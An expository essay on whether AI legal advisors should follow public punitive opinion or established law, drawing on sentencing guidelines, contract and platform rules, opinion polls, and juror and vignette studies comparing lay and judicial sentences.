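# Public views on punishment or established law: which should AI legal advisors follow?

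## The two standards and the three kinds of advice

An AI legal advisor is an AI model that recommends a criminal sentence, an outcome to a dispute or a penalty for an online post, while a person or an institution makes the final decision. Every such recommendation follows some standard, even if nobody chose it. Two possible standards are public opinion about what a wrong deserves and established law, which here covers statutes, sentencing guidelines, precedents, contracts and the written policies of online platforms.

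A robbery case shows how the two standards can differ. Suppose a 30-year-old man with no criminal record walks into a small English shop, threatens the assistant with a hammer and leaves with £300. He strikes nobody, but the assistant sleeps badly for some weeks. A jury convicts him. A polling firm then gives a thousand people a one-line description of the crime and asks what the sentence should be. Their median answer is seven years in prison. (This figure is invented, and a poll with different wording might produce one below the law's.) The Sentencing Council's *Robbery*, the guideline for street and small commercial robberies in England and Wales, gives a starting point of four years and a range of three to six. The judge, who has watched the man give evidence and believes he is remorseful, sentences him to three years.

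What should an AI legal advisor have recommended to that judge the evening before? Seven would follow the poll, and four would follow the guideline. Three would correctly predict this judge's decision, but predicting a decision is a different kind of advice from applying either standard.

The people in the poll gave a *punitive intuition*, a quick judgment of how much punishment a wrong deserves. They did not know that the man had a clean record or that the hammer touched nobody. If they had read the whole file, and perhaps discussed it with one another, they would have reached an *informed public judgment*, and the punishment they chose might have been higher, lower or the same. The guideline is an *institutional norm*, a standard set by a body with authority over the matter. An *alignment target* is the standard that developers train or instruct a model to match, and it could be any of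 the other three.

Public opinion also influences institutional norms, so the two standards are less distinct than they appear in the robbery example. Legislators answer to voters, and juries consist of lay people. In England, a new sentencing guideline now needs the consent of both the Lord Chief Justice, who heads the judiciary, and the Lord Chancellor, a government minister. According to the barristers' chambers Pump Court, consent can be refused where necessary to maintain public confidence.

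### What punishment is for

People who disagree about the right prison term for the hammer robbery may want punishment to serve different purposes. *Retribution* means punishing wrongdoers because they deserve it, and as much as they deserve. *Alternative punishments* (Mott and Solomon, 2024) describes the standard account of retribution, on which the hardship must be proportional to the wrong but need not be prison. *Deterrence* means punishing to discourage future wrongs. The Sentencing Advisory Council's *Sentencing Purposes*, a guide to the law in Victoria, Australia, separates specific deterrence, aimed at the offender, from general deterrence, aimed at everybody else.

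*Incapacitation* prevents crime by restricting the offender's movements during the sentence, so a fine does not incapacitate. *Rehabilitation* aims to reduce the risk of reoffending by addressing the reasons for the offence. *Proportionality* limits all of these aims by requiring that the penalty be no heavier than the wrong, or the aim pursued, warrants. A long prison term might keep the hammer robber off the streets and deter others, but still be too heavy for a robbery involving £300 and a threat.

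Legislatures have mostly not chosen among the purposes of punishment. In England, *Provisions applying to sentencing courts generally*, part of the Sentencing Code, lists punishment, the reduction of crime, rehabilitation, protection of the public and reparation to victims. The American federal statute, as published by govinfo, lists just punishment, deterrence, protection of the public and correctional treatment. Judges must consider every item, and neither list ranks them. Telling a model to "follow the purposes of sentencing" would therefore settle very little, and the figures for actual sentences come from other sources.

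### How a guideline produces a term

Under the English robbery guideline, the judge first finds a starting point for the sentence by grading the offender's culpability from A (high) to C (lesser) and the harm from 1 (serious) to 3 (none or minimal). Producing a weapon other than a blade or a firearm to threaten violence is culpability B. The harm is harder to grade because it depends on a judgment about how shaken the assistant was. The starting point is four years if the assistant's bad nights put the case in category 2, but two years if they count as minimal harm, which is category 3.

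Real judges face this choice. Crimeline's *Tyrone Conway* (2019), a report of an English appeal, describes a robber who had also produced a hammer. The sentencing judge found no physical or psychological harm because the victims were "made of stern stuff". He still placed the case in category 2, possibly towards category 3, and started from four years. Read literally, the grid would put a robbery with no harm in category 3, with a starting point of two years. But the judge had also read statements in which both women called the robbery frightening. A model that applied the grid literally could have started two years lower than one that copied the judge, and either approach could be defended as following the law.

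The judge raises the sentence from the starting point for factors such as previous convictions, planning or drunkenness, and lowers it for remorse, immaturity or the prospect of a job. The judge then considers any help given to the prosecution, a guilty plea, dangerousness, other offences and compensation. English courts must follow the guideline unless doing so would be contrary to the interests of justice.

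Statute can change what the resulting figure means. The lowest box in the robbery grid has a starting point of one year's custody. Under the *Sentencing Act 2026*, a court must suspend a term of twelve months or less unless there are exceptional circumstances or one of the listed exceptions applies, so many of these offenders will not go to prison. The Act also lets judges suspend terms of up to three years, up from two. The man with the hammer, sentenced to exactly three, might therefore not go to prison either, although somebody who tells a pollster "three years" may well mean three years in prison.

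American federal courts calculate sentences differently. A shop robbery can be a federal crime if it affects commerce between states even slightly; the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Robbery Offenses* (2026) gives the example of $538 taken from an Ohio pizza restaurant that bought its flour in Minnesota. The judge first works out an offence level from 1 to 43. The Commission's *Robbery* (2013) lists a base level of 20, and brandishing a hammer adds 3 because it counts as a dangerous weapon. Under the Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), in force since 1 November, a loss adds nothing unless it exceeds $25,000. If no other adjustment applies, the total is 23.

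The judge then places the defendant in one of six criminal history categories and finds the range in the table where that category meets the offense level. For a first offender at level 23, the range is 46 to 57 months; without the hammer, at level 20, it would be 33 to 41. In the worst criminal history category, level 23 gives 92 to 115 months, double the range for a first offender. Criminal history is one of the table's two axes, while the English guideline treats previous convictions as one aggravating factor among many.

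The range is advice to the judge. In 2005 the Supreme Court held that the guidelines, then mandatory, violated the right to a jury trial because judges were increasing sentences based on facts that no jury had found and no defendant had admitted. Judges must still calculate the range, and Mott and Solomon point out that a mistake in the calculation is a ground for setting the sentence aside. Judges must then consider the statutory factors and impose a sentence "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" for the purposes of punishment. A sentence outside the range on those grounds is a "variance". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026), about 33% of sentences in 2024 were variances. The guidelines manual also used to list reasons to "depart" from the range. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2025) deleted most of them but stressed that judges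 may still consider the same facts. A model that only looks up the range therefore leaves out the judge's second task, which is to decide whether the statutory factors call for a different sentence.

The guidelines are also much more exact about prison than about anything else. Mott and Solomon observe that the top of the recommended range for a fine can be ten times the bottom, and that the guidelines give almost no guidance on community service, apart from a note that more than 400 hours would burden the probation office. An advisor told to follow the institutional norm has little to follow there and will rely on some other standard.

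### Contracts, awards and platform penalties

Private disputes have no grid, but the ordinary rule in common-law countries is to put the injured party in the position that performance would have put them in. If a caterer agrees to serve a wedding for £5,000 and pulls out a week before, and the couple pay a replacement £7,000, they can recover £2,000. They cannot recover losses that they could reasonably have avoided, or that nobody could have foreseen when the parties made the contract. The caterer's reason for pulling out, whether a better-paid booking or a sick child, generally makes no difference to the sum. If the contract fixed a sum for cancellation, that sum usually replaces the calculation, unless a court finds it to be a penalty. Because the aim is compensation, this branch of law does not normally make a greedy caterer pay more, even if a lay person thinks it should.

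In arbitration, the parties agree to have a private decision-maker settle their dispute instead of a court. The arbitrator applies the law the parties chose and issues an award, which courts in most countries will enforce without reconsidering the merits. Under the United Nations' model arbitration law, which many countries have adopted, arbitrators may decide by what seems fair to them only if the parties have expressly authorised it. An AI legal advisor in this setting takes its standard from the parties' agreement, which may itself call for fairness.

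On an online platform, the institutional norm is the operator's written policy. A moderator decides which rule a post broke, how badly, and how often the account has broken rules before, then looks up the penalty on a scale. The scale typically runs from removal of the post with a warning, through increasingly long suspensions, to a permanent ban. This resembles the federal sentencing table, which also combines severity and history, and many policies leave similar room for context, such as satire or news reporting. Here, though, a company makes the rules, and legislatures have begun to limit what it may do. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, requires platforms to apply their restrictions proportionately and to give users reasons.

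### Questions that are easy to confuse

Ranking is the order of wrongs by seriousness, and amount is the number of years, pounds or days of suspension attached to each. If one person would give a shoplifter one month, a burglar one year and the hammer robber four years, and another would give them three months, three years and twelve years, the two agree on the ranking but differ threefold on every amount. Institutions can also change the amounts without changing the ranking. In its 2026 amendments, the U.S. Sentencing Commission raised every figure in its table of fines to keep up with inflation (at levels 20 to 22, the range went from $15,000 to $150,000 up to $20,000 to $200,000) but kept the order of the offence levels. A claim that a model "agrees with the public" or "agrees with judges" means little unless it specifies whether they agree on ranking or on amounts.

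Predicting what a court will do is also a different task from saying what it should do. A defence lawyer whose client is considering a guilty plea wants a forecast, and a good forecast has to account for the local judges' habits, good and bad. If a judge treats the same forecast as a recommendation, past practice becomes the norm, including its faults. When the Commission rewrote its explanation of the sentencing table in 2026, it took account of research on demographic disparities in whether defendants are imprisoned at all. A model that predicted sentences accurately would also predict those disparities.

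Advice leaves the decision to someone else, and an error in it does less harm if that person can catch it. Whether they can depends on what the advice contains. English judges have a statutory duty to give reasons for a sentence. Advice that says only "four years" supplies none, whereas a judge can check "culpability B, harm 2, clean record" line by line. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) note in *Human Realignment* that the European Union's AI Act classes systems as high-risk even when they only help judges to apply the law to facts.

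It also matters whose wishes an advisor follows. The robber wants the shortest possible sentence, while the shop assistant may want the longest. Commercial AI models try to satisfy the user, which is reasonable when advising a defendant but clearly wrong when advising a judge. Adding up all users' wishes would not show what sentence the majority considers just, because people tend to ask about their own cases.

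### Where a language model gets its standard

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, which includes statutes and appeal judgments as well as newspaper columns calling for longer sentences and forum threads about bad landlords. The model's default answer to the hammer case reflects some blend of these, in proportions nobody chose. Developers then use preference learning, in which people compare pairs of answers and further training makes the kind they favour more likely. If the raters are lay people working fast without the guideline in front of them, their choices may come close to punitive intuition; lawyers with a marking scheme would move the model toward different answers. Finally, a developer or a court can write instructions, for example by pasting in the robbery guideline and telling the model to apply it. Instructions are the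 easiest of these influences to inspect and change, but they may not override the leanings the model already has from training. Engel and colleagues see this as a problem for the rule of law, because judges have to apply the lawmaker's norms, which are not always the most popular ones. In their view, democratically legitimate bodies should decide how far the law differs from popular opinion, not the designers of language models.

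## What opinion polls on sentencing show

When pollsters ask whether the courts are too harsh, too lenient or about right, most people say too lenient. *Myths and Misconceptions* (Gelb, 2006), a review of the research for Victoria's Sentencing Advisory Council, found that 70% to 80% of respondents said this in surveys around the world over four decades. An AI legal advisor that took the answer literally would recommend more punishment than judges now impose, but it could not tell from the polls how much more, or for which offenders.

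### The newest figures

British opinion on sentencing has barely changed. *The public give tougher sentences than the justice system*, an analysis by the polling firm YouGov using court data from 2024, reports that 64% of Britons think sentences are not harsh enough, 18% think the courts get the balance about right and 3% think they are too harsh. The share who think sentences are not harsh enough has stayed between 60% and 70% since 2019. It is lower than Gelb's range only because the total includes people with no opinion; among those who gave one, the share is about 75%. *Public Knowledge of Sentencing Practice and Trends* (Roberts, Bild and colleagues, 2022) found almost the same among 1,844 adults in England and Wales in 2021. A government survey in 1996 put the figure at 79%.

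Australia's newest figures cover only New South Wales, its most populous state. According to *Public confidence in the NSW criminal justice system* (2026), a report by the state's crime statistics bureau (BOCSAR), 56% of people said sentences were too lenient in 2025, down from 66% in 2019. The share answering "about right" rose from 30% to 39%. But over the same six years, people lost confidence in the criminal justice system on all five of the survey's measures, including whether it meets victims' needs and deals with cases promptly.

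American opinion has swung much further. The polling company Gallup has asked six times since 1992 whether the criminal justice system is tough enough on crime, a question that covers the police as well as judges. The share answering "not tough enough" fell from 83% in 1992 to 41% in 2020, then rose to 58% in 2023. On some penalties, though, opinion has kept softening. Gallup's *Americans Prefer Tempered Crime-Fighting Methods*, from October 2025, reports that 41% wanted courts to treat violent offenders aged 14 to 17 as adults, down from 65% in 2000.

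U.S. support for the death penalty for murder peaked at 80% in 1994. Jones (2026) reported in *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level* that it had fallen to 49%, the first Gallup reading below half since 1971. Yet three months earlier, Cerda (2026) had reported majority support in *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder*, based on a Pew Research Center survey. When opinion is this evenly divided, a model told to follow the majority could reach opposite conclusions depending on which organisation's poll it used, even within the same year.

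### What the general question measures

The general question doesn't specify a crime, so respondents have to imagine one. Roberts and colleagues cite a 1983 Canadian study in which researchers asked people which offenders they had been thinking of, and most mentioned violent or repeat offenders. People also overestimate how much crime is violent. BOCSAR's respondents guessed, on average, that 53 of every 100 recorded crimes involve violence or the threat of it, but the true number is nine.

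Respondents must then compare the case they imagine with what courts now do, which few of them know. Roberts and colleagues tested knowledge and attitudes in the same survey, so they could compare the guesses of people who thought sentences were about right with those of people who thought them much too lenient.

| | Guess of those answering "about right" | Guess of those answering "much too lenient" | Actual figure |
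|---|---|---|---|
| Convicted rapists who go to prison | 49% | 37% | 96% |
| Convicted burglars who go to prison | 38% | 21% | 80% |
| Average prison sentence for rape | 5.5 years | 5.1 years | about 10 years |
| Average prison sentence for burglary | 15.3 months | 12.6 months | 29 months |

The people who wanted harsher sentences were further from the truth on every line, but those who were content with the courts were badly wrong too. Believing that most burglars avoid prison evidently does not make everyone punitive. Attitudes may also shape these beliefs, as the report acknowledges, because someone who is sure that the courts are soft will underestimate how many offenders are imprisoned.

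Most respondents to the same survey were also wrong about the trends in crime and sentencing. Crime had fallen substantially since 1996, but 62% believed it was higher. 56% believed that prison sentences had become shorter, although the average sentence rose by 37% between 2009 and 2019.

A formula from political science helps to show why these errors matter. Jennings, Farrall and colleagues (2017), in *Penal Populism and the Public Thermostat*, write the public's demand for tougher or softer policy as

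R = p* − p

where p* is the level people would ideally like, p is the current level, and R is the difference between them. "Too lenient" means that R is positive. But respondents can only subtract the level they believe in. Roberts and colleagues multiply the share of burglars who go to prison by the average prison sentence, which comes to 23 months per convicted burglar in reality and 6 months on the public's guesses. Somebody whose ideal was 15 months would therefore call the courts too lenient, although the courts already impose more than that person wants.

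Ignorance cannot be the whole explanation, however. According to the Scottish Sentencing Council's *National survey reveals public attitudes to sentencing in Scotland*, people there overestimate how many convicted adults receive a custodial sentence (the average guess is 30 in 100, and the true figure is 13), but many still think sentences are too lenient. The question covered all convictions, including minor ones, so people who pictured serious offenders would guess high. In New South Wales, the share of people calling sentences too lenient fell between 2019 and 2025. Better knowledge of burglary sentences or crime trends cannot have been the reason, because the average guess about how many burglars go to prison stayed near 40%, well below the true figure, and more people came to believe that property crime was rising.

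Correcting people's beliefs about crime and punishment has a modest effect on their views of sentencing. In *Public judgement on sentencing*, an Australian Institute of Criminology study of jurors in Tasmania, researchers sent jurors the judge's sentencing remarks from their own trial and a booklet of facts about crime and punishment. The share who thought sentences too lenient fell from 73% to 66% for violent offences and from 54% to 46% for property offences. Most kept their general view of sentences for violent offences, even though far fewer wanted a heavier sentence in the case they had heard. Many also kept their old beliefs about the facts, with 49% still underestimating how often convicted rapists go to prison.

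### How the wording changes the answer

Pollsters can ask people to name a sentence, which doesn't require them to know what courts currently impose. YouGov did this for 15 crimes. For burglary of a home, the median choice in England and Wales was three to four years, while the average sentence in 2024 was 17 months, counting penalties without custody as zero. For robbery, the courts' average was a little over two years and the median choice was five to nine, so the invented poll's seven years for the hammer robbery would have been an ordinary answer.

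These respondents did not need to know what courts do, so the gap is better evidence of a real difference than the answers to the general question. The gap may still be too large, because YouGov gave people only the name of the crime and they may have pictured the worst examples. The criminologist Mike Hough reports in *Public opinion and sentencing reform* that average public preferences come much closer to court practice when a survey describes a particular offender and a specific crime.

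People in the same poll did not want prison for every crime. For vandalism, 47% chose a community sentence, and for shoplifting, community service was the most common choice, at 35%. Views also varied by age. Among those aged 18 to 24, 62% wanted more than 20 years for rape, compared with 33% of those over 65. The public also ranked some crimes differently from the courts. It placed sexual assault level with robbery, at five to nine years, whereas most people convicted of sexual assault receive no immediate prison term. Sexual assault is a broad legal category, so some of the difference may again come from the cases people imagined.

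Even a number of years is ambiguous, because the public may want an offender to spend more of the sentence in prison than he will. Kelly, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and the Language of Sentencing*, asked people in England and Wales how much of a prison sentence an offender should spend in prison. The answer was 59% for a non-violent offence and 83% for a violent one. Under recent changes, many prisoners will serve only a third. A respondent who chooses four years for the hammer robber and wants him to serve 83% of it has in mind about three years and four months in prison, but a prisoner who serves a third is released after sixteen months. A model could therefore recommend the same sentence as the public and still recommend less than half the prison time the public had in mind.

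Support for prison weakens when the pollster offers an alternative. In Gallup's 2023 survey, 58% of Americans said the criminal justice system was not tough enough, but 64% wanted money and effort to go to problems such as addiction, homelessness and mental health, and only 35% preferred stronger law enforcement. *Most Americans do not like mass incarceration*, which drew on a separate survey of 1,000 people that year, found that few supported the country's heavy use of imprisonment. In a telephone survey of 6,005 Australians by Mackenzie, Spiranovic and colleagues, most were dissatisfied with the courts' sentences and gave highly punitive answers, but many strongly supported alternatives to prison for a range of offences.

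Public support for non-custodial sentences varies with the type of crime. In a survey for the House of Commons Justice Committee, described in New Law Journal's *Survey highlights public thoughts on sentencing* (2023), half of respondents supported such sentences for non-violent offences, while two-thirds opposed them for violent ones.

Mandatory sentences are penalties, often minimum terms, that a statute fixes in advance and a judge has little or no power to reduce. *Mandatory sentencing?* (Warner, Spiranovic and colleagues, 2018) reports that jurors in Victoria believed sentences in general are too lenient, yet gave mandatory sentences weak support and judges' discretion strong support. Jurors have sat through a trial and may value discretion more than other people do. But they shared the common view that sentences are too lenient, so a poll that reports only that view is a poor guide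 to whether people want to limit judges' discretion.

### Evidence that the demand is real

The history of imprisonment suggests that the public's wish for tougher punishment is more than an accident of wording, despite these criticisms. *The U.S. public's support for being tough on crime* (Enns, 2014) combined 33 poll questions, which pollsters had asked a total of 381 times between 1953 and 2010, into a single index of American punitiveness. The questions covered topics such as the death penalty, spending on crime and the harshness of the courts. The share of people giving the punitive answer varied greatly between questions, but on the seven main questions the shares rose and fell almost together, and the index measures that common movement.

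Enns's index of public punitiveness correlated at 0.82 with the yearly change in the American incarceration rate. The relationship held after Enns controlled for crime, illegal drug use, economic inequality and the strength of the Republican Party. Under this model, there would have been about 185,000 fewer incarcerations a year if punitiveness had stopped rising in the mid-1970s. Public opinion can affect imprisonment directly, as when voters in some states enacted "three strikes" laws, which require 25 years to life for a third felony. It can also act through legislators who need votes, and through the judges and chief prosecutors that many states elect.

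Jennings and colleagues ran a similar test for England and Wales, where judges do not stand for election. They used 2,007 poll results and concentrated on 1980 to 2013. Punitive opinion rose with recorded crime, peaked around 2005, and fell after crime had begun to fall. Changes in imprisonment also tracked opinion, though less closely than in America, with a correlation of 0.47 across little more than thirty yearly observations. Jennings and colleagues left attitudes to the death penalty out of their main index because they moved the other way. Between 1986 and 2012, support for the death penalty dropped from 74% to 55%, while support for stiffer sentences rose from 73% to 79%.

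Public opinion can follow the crime rate even though most people are wrong about crime, because they can misjudge the amount of crime in any year and still become somewhat less punitive, on average, as it falls. The percentage who call sentences too lenient is therefore weak evidence of what sentences they want, but a change in that percentage can be good evidence that their attitudes have changed.

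These correlations leave some doubt about whether the public leads politicians or politicians lead the public. Enns found that public support for being tough on crime rose before Congress paid more attention to crime, which counts against the idea that politicians simply created that support. Jennings and colleagues accept that the media, politicians or organised interests might still shape the attitudes they measured. Even if public opinion does influence policy, that does not by itself make the policy legitimate. Enns finds it hard to reconcile the result with democratic ideals, because as imprisonment grew, the prison population went from mostly white to majority African American and Latino.

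### What a model would learn from polls alone

A legal advisor trained only on these surveys would learn from the general question to recommend longer sentences, but lengthening them might never improve the polls. In England and Wales, sentences have grown much longer since the 1990s, while the share of people calling them too lenient has hardly changed. Roberts and colleagues conclude that most people do not notice the increases.

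An AI advisor that followed polls on named crimes could recommend specific sentence lengths. It would recommend five to nine years for the man with the hammer, and the same for a robber with ten previous convictions who had broken the assistant's jaw, because the pollster asked only about "robbery". It would also learn that many people prefer community sentences for vandals and shoplifters, which is useful, and that opinion had softened in New South Wales but not in Britain. The polls would not show how much a clean record or genuine remorse should reduce a sentence. If its training data included the Victorian jurors' views, the advisor would learn that people want judges to be free to weigh such factors, but it would have no figures to use in advising them.

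## Studies that put the same case to judges and to the public

Because polls on named crimes have limits, some researchers have given judges and lay people the same offender to sentence. In many of these studies, the lay people are about as lenient as the judges or more lenient, but in others they are still harsher after reading the full file. Anyone who hopes to train an AI legal advisor on informed public judgment needs to know why the results differ, because the same public can look severe or mild depending on how researchers collect its views.

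### Jurors in real trials

In Australia, as in England, the jury decides whether the defendant is guilty and the judge decides the sentence. Jurors who convict have nonetheless seen the offender and heard the evidence, and in 2005 Murray Gleeson, then Chief Justice of the High Court of Australia, suggested surveying them about the punishment. Researchers did so between 2007 and 2009 in the Tasmanian study mentioned earlier. Judges invited each jury that had convicted to stay and listen to the lawyers' arguments about the sentence. Before the judge announced the sentence, the jurors wrote down their own, choosing from a list that reminded them of the alternatives to prison.

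The Australian Institute of Criminology reports on a study of 698 jurors from 138 trials. Of these jurors, 52% chose a more lenient sentence than the judge later imposed, and 44% chose a harsher one. Yet 80% of the same jurors said that courts in general were too lenient on sex offenders. In property cases, jurors were more than twice as likely to choose a milder sentence than the judge's as a harsher one, while in cases of violence, sex or drugs they split almost evenly.

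After receiving the judge's sentence and reasons, 90% of the jurors who replied called the sentence appropriate, but half of them said only "fairly appropriate". When asked what the sentence should have been, 37.5% of jurors named something harsher, so some must have called a sentence appropriate while thinking it too low. Reading the judge's reasons may also have changed some jurors' minds, especially those who had first wanted a milder sentence than the judge's. Only 18% of them still wanted one afterwards, compared with 57% of those who had first wanted a harsher one. Developers who collect lay judgments to train a model should therefore ask for them before showing anybody the official answer.

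In a later, larger study in neighbouring Victoria, *Measuring jurors' views on sentencing* (Warner, Davis and colleagues, 2016), 987 jurors from 124 trials proposed sentences for the offenders they had convicted. According to the University of Tasmania's *The Jury Projects*, 62% were more lenient than the judge. Bega District News' *Court result anger constant but deserved* gives the average gap as 12 months, but the Bendigo Advertiser's *Think sentences are too soft* seems to give that figure only for the 62% who were more lenient, in which case the gap across all jurors would be smaller.

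Sexual offences were the exception. Only half of the Victorian jurors in those trials were more lenient than the judge, and the share fell to 36% when the victim was under 12. The claim that informed jurors are more lenient than judges therefore holds for the sample as a whole but not for one of the gravest crimes in it.

Judges and jurors also disagreed about what should count in the offender's favour. The Sentencing Advisory Council's *Factors Relevant to Sentencing* (2019) found that both groups gave more weight to aggravating factors than to mitigating ones, but they differed more on the mitigating ones. A later national study with a particular focus on sexual offences, *Juror and community views of the guilty plea sentencing discount*, asked about one mitigating factor, the guilty plea. It drew on 989 jurors, 450 people who had come for jury service but not joined a jury, and 306 online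 respondents. Only a third would have supported a lower sentence in their case if the offender had pleaded guilty. Courts in many countries have long given this discount, partly because a plea spares witnesses a trial. An AI advisor trained on these answers would often leave out the discount.

American jurors have differed even more from judges. Mott and Solomon describe a 2010 study by Judge Gwin, in which 261 jurors in 22 federal cases each proposed a prison term. The jurors' terms averaged 65 months, the judges' 125, and the bottom of the guideline range 138. In individual cases, jurors were sometimes far more lenient than the guidelines and sometimes far harsher. Jurors who had convicted a man of distributing child pornography recommended an average of 14.5 months, when the guideline minimum was 262. In a heroin case, the jurors' average was 19.4 years, nearly twice the guideline maximum.

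The Australian answers came from volunteers, which may make jurors look milder than they are. Only 36% of eligible Tasmanian jurors responded, including 59% in Hobart and 14% in the smaller city of Burnie. *Gauging public opinion on sentencing* (Warner, Davis and colleagues, 2009), an early report on the first 51 trials, found that participants were better educated than Tasmanians in general. Three of those juries returned no questionnaires. A court official thought that the offenders and their families might have intimidated the jurors in one of the three. Those jurors could well have wanted heavier sentences than those who replied.

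The cases are also unusual because jurors see only defendants who deny the charge, so the judges' sentences in these studies include no discount for a guilty plea. If the same offenders had pleaded guilty, the judges would have given lower sentences but most jurors, judging by the national study, would not. The jurors might then have seemed less lenient compared with the judges. Since most convictions follow a guilty plea, a model trained on jurors' sentences would have learned from a minority of cases.

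### The same file without the trial

The Netherlands has no juries, so Dutch researchers used written case materials to study how the public would sentence. *Bridging the gap between judges and the public* (De Keijser, van Koppen and Elffers, 2007) combined a survey of 2,127 people with two sentencing experiments, one on 180 criminal court judges and one on 917 members of the public. The researchers expected lay people who read the same detailed case file as the judges to choose the same sentences. They expected lay people who read a short newspaper report of the case to be much harsher than those who read the file.

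As the second hypothesis predicted, readers of the short, unbalanced newspaper reports preferred much harsher sentences than readers of the full case file. Contrary to the first hypothesis, even the readers of the file remained much more punitive than the judges. The newspaper result matters for developers because a model that learned what offenders deserve from readers' reactions to news stories would learn to favor the harsher sentences.

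People can want harsher sentences without wanting to decide them. Leiden University, in an account of de Keijser's research, reports that most Dutch people opposed introducing juries and thought criminal procedure should stay with the experts.

*The public sense of justice in Scandinavia* (Balvig, Gunnlaugsson and colleagues, 2015) compared three ways of asking people in the five Nordic countries about sentencing. Researchers asked simple questions by telephone, posted questionnaires with *vignettes* (short written descriptions of a crime and an offender), and held focus groups after showing a film of a mock trial. On the telephone, people wanted stiffer sentences. People given the vignettes chose less prison on average than judges did, and the focus groups were more lenient still. Balvig and colleagues conclude that people become less punitive as they get more information and come closer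 to the people involved. The design cannot separate those two causes, because the film supplied both, and focus group members also influence one another.

*Attitudes towards Punishment in the Nordic Countries*, which reports on the same project, adds that people in these countries, like those in England and Wales, underestimated how severely courts punish. More recent surveys suggest that people still say, when asked in general, that punishments are too lenient. About two-thirds of people in Iceland say this, according to *Is the Public More Punitive then the Criminal Courts* (2025), published by NSfK, the Nordic research council for criminology. NOVA's *Rettsoppfatning i Norge* (2022) found that Norwegians want stricter sentences but greatly underestimate how severe current sentences are.

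Olaussen (2011), a member of the Nordic team, gave two reasons in *De nordiske rettsbevissthetsundersøkelsene* for doubting its conclusion that most people prefer milder punishments. One concerned the list of punishments that respondents could choose from. This objection is serious in principle, since a list with many mild options can draw answers towards them. Olaussen's colleagues replied, in NSfK's *The public sense of justice in Scandinavia*, that the criticisms hardly invalidated the study's "very clear results", though they accepted that researchers with more money could vary the film. Olaussen (2014), in *Concordance between Actual Level of Punishment and Punishments suggested by Lay People*, concluded that Norwegians suggest punishments in line with the actual level but with less imprisonment. Both sides therefore find that the public wants less prison than the courts impose, but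 they disagree about whether it wants less punishment overall.

### Kinds of punishment, lengths of sentence and averages

In a Finnish study, the same answers made either the public or the judges look harsher, depending on how severity was measured. Kääriäinen (2018), in *Knowledge, punitive attitudes and punitive gap*, gave seven vignettes to 1,251 members of the public and 192 district court judges. He first ranked the types of punishment from least to most severe: no penalty, fines, suspended prison terms, community service and immediate imprisonment. By this measure, the public was harsher than the judges on five of the seven crimes, most of all on violence against a partner and drunk driving. The judges were harsher on tax fraud and, slightly, on drug smuggling. But when Kääriäinen compared the length of immediate prison terms, which he could do for five crimes, the judges were harsher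 on all five.

The rape vignette shows how this can happen. About half of the lay respondents chose immediate prison, compared with about three in ten judges. Of those lay respondents, 35% set a term of eight months or less, whereas nearly nine in ten of the judges who chose prison set a term of between one and three years. A lay respondent who chose three months in prison, when most judges would not have imprisoned the offender, was harsher in the kind of punishment but lowered the average length of the public's prison terms. Another 20% of the lay respondents who chose prison wanted three years or more, a term that none of the judges imposed, so the public was more divided than the judges rather than simply harsher or milder.

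The two groups also had slightly different tasks. Kääriäinen asked the judges what punishment current legal practice would prescribe, while the lay people chose the one they thought right. A judge who considered Finnish rape sentences too low would still have given the usual term. The gap is therefore between the public and an institutional norm, which is the comparison that matters for an AI advisor. There may be no such gap between the public and the judges' private opinions.

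When opinions vary this much, the choice of average can determine whether the public appears harsher or milder than the judge. Suppose nine people sentence the man with the hammer, and their answers, invented here for illustration, are 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 15 and 20 years. The mean is just over six years and the median is three. If the judge gives four years, the public appears about two years harsher than the judge by the mean, but one year milder by the median. Five of the nine wanted less than the judge gave, and only two wanted more.

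In a study published in 2002, the criminologist André Kuhn compared the answers of lay people and judges in Switzerland. The public's mean answer was harsher than the judges', but its median was not, because a minority of very severe answers pulled the mean up. Kääriäinen summarises Kuhn's work as showing no great difference between the two groups, except that lay people were milder on fraud.

The main Australian figure, the share of jurors who were more lenient than the judge, works like a median, since a juror who wants thirty years counts no more than one who wants slightly more than the judge. Gwin's figure of 65 months is a different kind of average, which a few severe jurors could have raised, so its distance below the judges' 125 months is more striking. Developers face the same choice between mean and median. If they train a model to predict the average number of years, it will follow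 the mean, and in the invented example it would recommend a sentence that seven of the nine people consider far too long. Preference learning should come closer to the median. Each rater picks the better of two answers, so seven of the nine would choose three years over six, and a rater with extreme views would count no more than any other.

### When prison is one option among several

Most studies ask lay people how long an offender should spend in prison. Mott and Solomon tested whether that question makes the public seem more in favor of prison than it is. They recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and kept 237 after an attention check. Each participant read about one crime by "John", a 26-year-old with no criminal record who had pleaded guilty. In the first version, he sold marijuana on the street and carried a pound of it. In the second, he charged homeowners facing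 foreclosure $1,000 each for help he never gave, taking over $100,000 in total. In the third, he robbed a bank of $10,000 using a threatening note, with a revolver that stayed in his pocket. In the fourth, he helped run a cocaine ring while carrying a handgun.

Half of the participants, chosen at random, could only set a prison term. The others could also order a fine, community service, forfeiture of the proceeds and *supervised release*, a period after prison in which the offender reports to a probation officer, takes drug tests and needs permission to leave the state. Mott and Solomon then found 630 similar offenders in twenty years of federal sentencing records.

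They averaged the logarithms of the sentences, which limits the pull of extreme answers. Converted back into years, the typical sentences were as follows.

| | Lay people, prison only: prison | Lay people, all options: prison | Lay people, all options: supervised release | Judges: prison | Judges: supervised release or probation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling marijuana | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
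| Wire fraud | 7.4 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Bank robbery | 7.6 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 6.6 | 3.8 |
| Cocaine conspiracy | 7.3 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 8.0 | 4.9 |

Participants with more options gave prison terms that were almost three years shorter on average across the four crimes, and added almost exactly that much supervised release. For wire fraud, they chose 4.3 years of prison and 3.0 of supervision, nearly the same total as the 7.4 years of prison that the other group chose. The match may be partly luck, because only about thirty people sentenced each crime under each set of options, and the results would also fit an overall difference of nearly two years in either direction. The drop in prison terms is more certain, although in the two drug cases it was too small to distinguish from chance.

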